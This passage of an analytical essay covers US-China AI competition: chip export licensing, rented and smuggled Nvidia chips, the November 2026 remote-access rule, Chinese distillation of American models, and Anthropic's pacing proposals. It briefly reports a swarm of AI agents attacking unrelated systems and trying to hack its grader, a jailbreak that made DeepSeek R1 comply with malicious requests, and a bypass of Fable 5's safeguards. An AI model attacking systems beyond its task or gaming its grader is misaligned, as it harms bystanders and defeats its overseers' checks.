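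The licensing rule would have allowed the sale of 2 million H200s to China only if American customers had bought 4 million, roughly the number of Hopper chips of all kinds, including the H100, that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China. Sales of a million might have been possible, and would have increased Chinese compute by more than a third and cut the gap to about 4.5 to 1. The policy's opponents were therefore right about the risk, but Beijing's refusal prevented most of it.

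The H200 is also better suited to some work than this count suggests. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, whom Tao also quotes, says its main strength is running large language models, but that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of those tasks. If so, the H200 helps China most with running models, where China needs it least, and is harder to replace for training. Xiang Ligang, another expert Tao quotes, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time because large training clusters are expensive.

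### What the US got in return

The clearest trade was chips for rare-earth magnets. On April 4, 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Carmakers and arms manufacturers abroad soon ran short. Days later the US stopped H20 sales to China. When it reversed that decision in July, Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks.

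China used rare earths as leverage again that autumn. After BIS extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies in September, Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. Rare earths therefore did more to loosen American controls than any change in the AI race. In the H200 deal, by contrast, the publicly announced price was money from Nvidia rather than a concession from Beijing.

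The compute gap explains little of this. The US reversed its policy on the H20 between April and July 2025 without a matching change in the gap. BIS justified the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which is also the usual argument for stricter controls. The gap explains even less of Beijing's behavior. China accepted a larger short-term chip shortage to build an industry that Washington could not cut off, whereas closing the gap as fast as possible would have meant taking every H200 on offer.

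There is no public sign that the US offered these chips in return for a commitment on AI safety. The announced terms of the 2025 bargains concerned tariffs, minerals and export rules, and the H200 licences add conditions on supply, chip testing and customer screening. American officials were willing to regulate who could use an H200 after it reached China, so a condition on how buyers test their models would not have gone much further. Beijing might well have rejected such a condition, since it was already turning the chips away without one.

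## Rented and smuggled chips, and the US rule of November 2026

While Nvidia's licensed sales to China stalled, Chinese developers got much more American computing power by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, usually legally, and by buying smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that rented chips supplied about 24 percent of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggled chips about 22 percent, according to Jeong (정, 2026) in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24.

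The rented share is higher in ChinaTalk's figures, at more than a third. The two estimates roughly agree on the amount rented, about a million H100-equivalents (H100e), but they differ on China's total. The institute expects it to reach 4.6 million by the end of 2026, while ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million.

### Why renting was legal

US export controls covered shipments of chips but not their use over the internet. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not apply to supplying computing capacity this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

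Ownership of the data centre did matter, because since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. It became less clear whether they still needed one in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. A year later BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese-owned companies abroad had bought in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. None of this affected Chinese developers that rented from Malaysian or Singaporean owners.

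### Training abroad, running models at home

Data-centre staff told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that Chinese companies commonly train their models abroad, where they can use the best chips, and run them at home, where less powerful chips are good enough. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) republished Caijing's article as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* in August 2026. Much of the new capacity abroad is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Data centres there had contracts for less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and now have more than 2,300.

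Kimi K3 drew US officials' attention to the practice. On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced the model, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. Renting the cluster would not in itself have been illegal. By August 7, BIS was investigating how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

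Congress was already working on regulating remote access to chips before K3 made the issue more urgent. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and the bill went to the Senate. It would treat remote access to a chip like the export of one.

### How good is the smuggling evidence?

The best-documented cases come from prosecutors and journalists. US prosecutors have brought charges alleging a scheme to get about $2.5 billion worth of servers, made by the American company Supermicro, to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative reporting to estimate that nearly 300,000 H100e of chips had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025.

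Estimates of how many chips are smuggled have to include undetected cases. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and reached a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
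| ChinaTalk | Total to date | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or at least a million H100e | None given |

The low end of Epoch AI's range is about equal to the documented cases, so it would be right only if almost no smuggling went undetected. The true figure is probably well above it. But several of the estimates start from the same court cases and news reports, so they are not independent.

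Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If, for illustration, a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. That is roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, so if that estimate is right, most must have taken other routes.

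Nanos and colleagues point to a larger mismatch, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence. The prices are better evidence of smuggling, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. This makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but it does not establish the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which rests partly on data that Nanos and colleagues have not published.

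*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade data, company data and Chinese government records to trace how restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The paper also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American investigation.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

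Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The US had been investigating whether Megaspeed also sent chips into China.

Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

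The claims in the affair are not equally well supported:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huang had a relationship with the executive | Huang admitted it |
| The executive worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials' suspicion; Elon Musk and David Sacks have publicly cast doubt on it |
| Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies | Widely reported |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | Suspected |
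| Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS | Reported by news organisations |
| The US restricted exports to Megaspeed | Established by the Entity List notice |

An Entity List decision does not require a criminal conviction, so the listing does not prove the smuggling claim. The reported pause matters more for export policy than Huang's private life. If the reports are accurate, an investigation into one of the largest suspected diversion cases stalled after the seller's lawyer called the regulator. According to Grunewald, the Justice Department later took over the investigation.

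### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the government is still collecting comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS announcement.

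The rule still controls the movement and use of chips, and it does not classify cloud computing as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or Macau, so foreign subsidiaries are included. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones on that scale.

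"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is very little compute for a leading developer, but it is still useful. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 used 2,048 H800s and would have taken almost five months on 758 H800s.

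Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the administration can be strict or generous. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media.

A separate part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports of advanced chips to them now need a licence, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

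The third part tightens the January 2025 rule that makes contract chipmakers presume an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. A Chinese company could try to get around that rule by ordering through a design firm set up in a third country. The new rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they or their parent companies are in countries that need a licence for AI chips. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported that BIS had sharply narrowed a fast track through approved packaging companies, and that this could hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms.

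BIS also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, including a little-noticed control on exporting the weights of certain AI models. The US now restricts Chinese access to chips more tightly and access to model weights less.

### Enforcing and evading it

A data centre operator knows how many chips each customer rents, so it can easily tell when a customer passes the limit, but it may not know who the customer really is. The rule therefore requires data centre operators, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A Chinese developer could still hide behind a shell company or rent through an intermediary. Doing so was already risky before November, because deceiving a supplier about ownership could break US law.

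Developers could also split their rentals among many data centres. BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Splitting would be a poor way to train a large model, because a run that needs 100,000 H100s would take at least 132 unconnected sites, and chips at different sites could not exchange results fast enough. Splitting would work much better for running finished models, because a single copy needs far fewer chips than the limit allows. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, and Chinese companies went abroad mainly to train models.

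The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to police, since the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. Another gap is in the United States, where Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. A chip that never leaves the country does not appear to fall under a rule about exports and foreign transfers.

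BIS has few people to find violations. It had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress provides the money, according to Jeong. It can enforce the rule better by threatening to cut off future chips. A data centre that breaks the rule risks losing access to Nvidia's next generation, which for a large operator is probably worse than a fine. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

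The rule does not seem to limit how non-Chinese companies use Chinese models. If a Malaysian or American company downloads Kimi and runs it for its own customers, no Chinese company is renting the chips. Bresnick argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The US could therefore widen the compute gap while American models still lose users to Chinese ones.

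### Could the lag grow to nine months?

Ahmed bases the forecast of a lag of up to nine months on three pressures: export controls, of which the rule is only one part, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and an American crackdown on distillation. According to Reuters reports that Jeong summarises, Z.ai has already had difficulty developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, and Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad.

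Longer gaps between releases would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model were as competitive at release as before. The average lag is the lag at release plus half the time between releases, so lengthening that time from six months to twelve would add three months. The effect on the national lag would be smaller, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

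Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese compute to grow from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. Those totals include rented chips, which it expected to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and replaced none, they would have 6 million H100e at the end of 2027, almost a third less than forecast but still 30 percent more than a year earlier.

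The rule would then make the compute gap about 1.47 times as large. By the logarithmic formula that links the compute gap to the lag, this would add five months to the lag if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a little over two months if it grows 7.5-fold, and about one month if it grows 52-fold. The lag could quite plausibly reach nine months if it starts at Epoch AI's long-run average of seven. The rule alone would probably not bring it to nine from the three months that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

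Any effect of the rule will take time to show, since existing rentals can continue until February. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Chinese AI companies contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity in the week before the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) examines that report. A reservation would not exempt a company from the rule, but smuggling and generous licensing could both reduce the rule's effect.

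### Responses in Asia and the Shenzhen meeting

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17 (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Singapore was more cautious and said it was reviewing the controls (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026).

Businesses reacted faster than governments. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing capacity to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. These companies stand to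 lose business that was legal when they planned for it, and the chips they give up may well go to American customers.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The rule came out days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, but the scandal probably explains the timing better than the summit does. BIS had been looking into rentals since August, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the move could help the department answer its critics. The meeting went ahead despite Beijing's warning, but it is unclear whether the rule made either side more or less willing to agree on AI. The rule gave Trump a new concession to offer, because case-by-case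 licensing lets the US restore some Chinese access without changing the rule. It also gave Beijing another reason to suspect that American talk of AI safety is meant to keep China behind.

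## Chinese training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers can also gain from American computing power without renting chips, by training their models on the outputs of American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this practice, called distillation, the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

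### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In the fullest form of distillation, a developer runs the same text through a strong model (the teacher) and a weaker one (the student), and adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a", and the teacher gives "cough" 60 percent, "rash" 30 percent and "headache" 10 percent. From this one step the student learns that all three words are plausible, and how plausible each is.

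This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which companies selling closed models do not normally give their customers. A customer gets only the written answer, so the student trains on the token the teacher picked, and L becomes −log q(w) for that token. If the token is "cough", the student learns nothing from that answer about the other two words. But if the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, "rash" will appear in about 30 percent of its answers, and the average of the second formula over many answers equals the first. The student can therefore learn the same probabilities from written answers, though more slowly, and collecting those answers takes only ordinary access to the model.

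The teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answer, such as setting out a proof, fixing code or using a tool. A few thousand examples can help. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Broad knowledge transfers less well, because even millions of answers cover only part of the information in the teacher model. Safeguards may not transfer at all, since a developer can leave the teacher model's refusals out of the training data. Anthropic notes that CAISI found a 2025 version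 of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. However, a developer could also neglect safeguards without distilling.

Training on the answers takes little compute. Thirty million answers, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, come to 60 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the text in DeepSeek V3's main training run. A model of V3's size could process them in about five hours on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. Building a base model good enough to learn from the answers and running reinforcement learning both take more compute. Anthropic argues that chip controls therefore limit distillation as well. That is true for a developer starting from nothing, but one that already has a strong base model can train on a new model's answers with little compute.

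### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, gave the most detailed figures. It accused three companies in February and added Alibaba in a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried.

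| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the first three campaigns and almost 25,000 in Alibaba's, which it said ran for six and a half weeks from April 22. It said it had traced the accounts with high confidence, and that it had traced Moonshot's by matching data in the requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

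The White House took up the accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios of its science office wrote in a memo to government departments that entities mainly in China were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named the four companies in the table, along with StepFun and Z.ai. They put the total since late 2024 at billions of tokens across millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk.

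Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. China's Commerce Ministry answered the September accusations the next day, calling them groundless. Its spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that China would retaliate if the US used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the American agencies published no evidence. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

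The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The ministry's defence of the technique does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that such distillation campaigns are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

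The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026) asked whether a company has a defensible business if rivals can copy its model. Anthropic could gain from sanctions on cheaper competitors. It also has an interest in blaming distillation for Chinese progress, because the alternative explanation is that the chip controls it supports have not worked. Its figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them. Reuters reporters, who are more independent, found distillation of American models described openly in Chinese papers and patents, including a 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These documents confirm the practice, but not the scale that Anthropic alleges.

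### How much of the closeness it explains

The public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese company, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* concedes while arguing for sanctions. Similarities between models are weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a model trained on that text can pick up their habits without its developer ever querying them.

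ByteDance offers the best comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, and it is the only major Chinese developer that Anthropic has not accused of doing so. Several smaller companies that Anthropic has accused have since overtaken it, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance is not short of chips by Chinese standards, so the fact that it fell behind suggests that distillation helps considerably. Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive in its AI research team, said distillation would be the easiest way to get a highly capable model within a few months. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports that the team chose not to distill partly because adding trillions of distilled tokens would make it hard to tell whether its own training methods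 were improving.

But ByteDance is only one company, and it differs from its rivals in other ways. It has to serve the users of China's most popular AI app, which takes compute away from research. It also has reason to advertise its restraint, since its founder is wary of further American scrutiny, according to *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026). Zhu's "trillions" is also far more than Anthropic's figures suggest. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, even the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would yield only about 58 billion tokens. Either Chinese companies collect far more than Anthropic has detected, or these campaigns were much smaller than what Zhu had in mind.

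Kimi K3 offers mixed evidence about how much Moonshot relied on American models. It did best at coding and agent tasks, which Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted, and worst at hacking. Distillation from Claude might produce that pattern, but customers also pay for coding and agent tasks, so Moonshot had another reason to focus on them. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers only in the last stage of training. Yet K3 beat Fable 5 on about a third of Moonshot's published benchmarks, which is harder to explain by simple copying. Moonshot may have learned from earlier American models, but it must also have done a lot of its own work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown that a model can learn long reasoning without examples from a teacher model.

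If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close behind American ones, the lag should grow after American companies tighten access. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had strengthened its detection and account checks, and Moonshot's next two major models were still no more than about three months behind at release. But if Anthropic is right about Alibaba, the largest distillation campaign began two months after that announcement, so access had not really tightened. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of why the gap is small in coding and agent work, and less of it elsewhere. The published evidence does not establish that it is the main reason.

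### From controlling chips to controlling models

Export controls on chips do not stop Chinese companies from querying American models, so governments and companies have begun to treat access to models as something to control separately. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to list companies that extract American models' capabilities, and would let the president freeze their assets. In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July.

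The most drastic step came on June 12 and had little to do with distillation. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is-informed" letter that it needed a licence to transfer Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that night (Kahn, 2026).

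The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that those safeguards were stronger than any previous model's and that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried officials, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

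The directive lasted less than three weeks, but it set a precedent. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended export law, which had covered transfers of sensitive technology, to merely using a model. Such controls are harder to target at models than at chips. A chip goes to one buyer, but millions of people use a model and its owner may not know their nationality, so the ban on foreigners cut off Americans too. A licence requirement limited to Chinese companies would do less damage, but Anthropic already refuses to sell to them, and that did not prevent the campaigns it describes.

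### If the leader slows down

If Chinese developers learn from released American models, slowing American development would slow them too. People who warn that China will overtake the US during any slowdown often also say that China advances by copying. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out the tension between these claims and asks whether the US could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. Anthropic's account of MiniMax offers some support for the idea that Chinese developers learn from American releases. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to that model within 24 hours.

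A simple model shows what is at stake. Let L be the Chinese lag in months, and f the speed at which Chinese developers would advance with no new American work to learn from, as a fraction of their present speed. Let s be the fraction by which American developers slow down, so that s = 1 is a complete halt. If both sides now advance equally fast and the help from American work shrinks in proportion to the slowdown, China catches up after

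T = L / (f × s)

If China is six months behind and its developers need no help from American models (f = 1), they catch up six months into an American halt. If f is one-half, catching up takes a year, or two years if American developers halve their speed instead of halting.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a halt. Those figures imply that f is between one-third and two-thirds. But the figures are judgments, and they reflect Chinese companies' use of American algorithms as well as distillation. mtslive calls its own version of the argument speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

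The argument is also weaker for catching up than for overtaking. A halt would leave the last American model on sale. Chinese developers could keep learning from it until they matched it, and would only then have to find the next advance themselves. They might do so faster than their record suggests, because a company that can no longer copy has more reason to invest in its own research. Zhu expects distillation to become less useful anyway, as models do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that don't appear as text.

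Unlike slower development, a longer delay between internal use and public release could widen the American lead, because followers would have less to learn from while American research continued. It would also cost American companies revenue, and it would not reduce the risks of the models they were using internally.

If the US managed to block distillation, slowing its own AI development would do less to slow China. The Chinese lag would probably grow, but f would move closer to 1, meaning that Chinese progress would depend less on the American pace. With a six-month lag and f at one-half, China would need a year to catch up after an American halt. If blocking distillation raised f to 0.8, the lag would have to grow to almost ten months for catching up to still take a year.

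## Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development while keeping the chip lead

In 2026 Anthropic began to argue for slower AI development while still pressing the US government to tighten its chip controls on China. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, connects the two by saying that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On that view, tighter controls give them more time for safety work. China's government treats the plan as another attempt to hold it back.

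### From a longer lead to a slower pace

In its May paper on 2028, Anthropic wanted a US lead over China of 12 to 24 months and did not propose slowing down. It wanted this lead partly because a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions. It also wrote that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the US has a large advantage in capability. In its favourable scenario, China has no equivalent of a breakthrough 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, and the US uses its advantage to press China on AI governance and trade.

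The newsletter ChinAI doubted the deadline in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. It asked why the date was now 2028, when in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. The two dates don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic expects such AI to have arrived by 2028. But repeated warnings of an imminent deadline are a good reason to check the basis for each new one.

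In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company hands a growing share of its development work to AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The company concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic asked only for the option, though many people took this as a call to pause immediately. The company thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than one by well-resourced laboratories in several countries, each able to check on the others.

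In a longer policy essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, so cooperation would come more from the appeal of membership than from a treaty between equals.

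Support for slowing then spread to other companies. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later reached 1,324, and Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signers wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet. Their request was also not conditional on a longer American lead.

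By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

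Amodei also argued that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and possibly dominate democracies militarily.

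In May, Anthropic treated the lead as leverage to preserve, and by September it also saw it as time that could be used to slow development. If a company slows down by its whole lead, its rivals catch up, which creates the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warned about in May.

### What Anthropic proposes and what it has done

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

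1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei restated the third step in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), specifying that the US should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He no longer treated a bigger lead as a precondition for coordination, if he ever had, but he kept the controls out of any deal.

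The November essay adds five principles for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describe them together with Anthropic's voluntary measures.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published a redacted risk report in August |
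| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and power to block a release, a training run or internal use | Paused some model launches |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment |
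| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January |

The six-week delay is the most substantial of these measures. Amodei notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its place by waiting six weeks. The 14-day wait is much weaker. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks after Fable 5, so two weeks is a sixth of the time between models, and the older model can keep doing research during the wait. AI Futures Project suggests about nine months for a similar rule.

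All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it. Amodei acknowledges this and argues for a law because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. He says a law would not let China catch up if the US also blocked exports of chips and chipmaking tools, ended remote access to data centres, protected model weights and cracked down on distillation. The November rule on rented chips had put part of that list in place two weeks earlier.

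### Does a lead buy safety?

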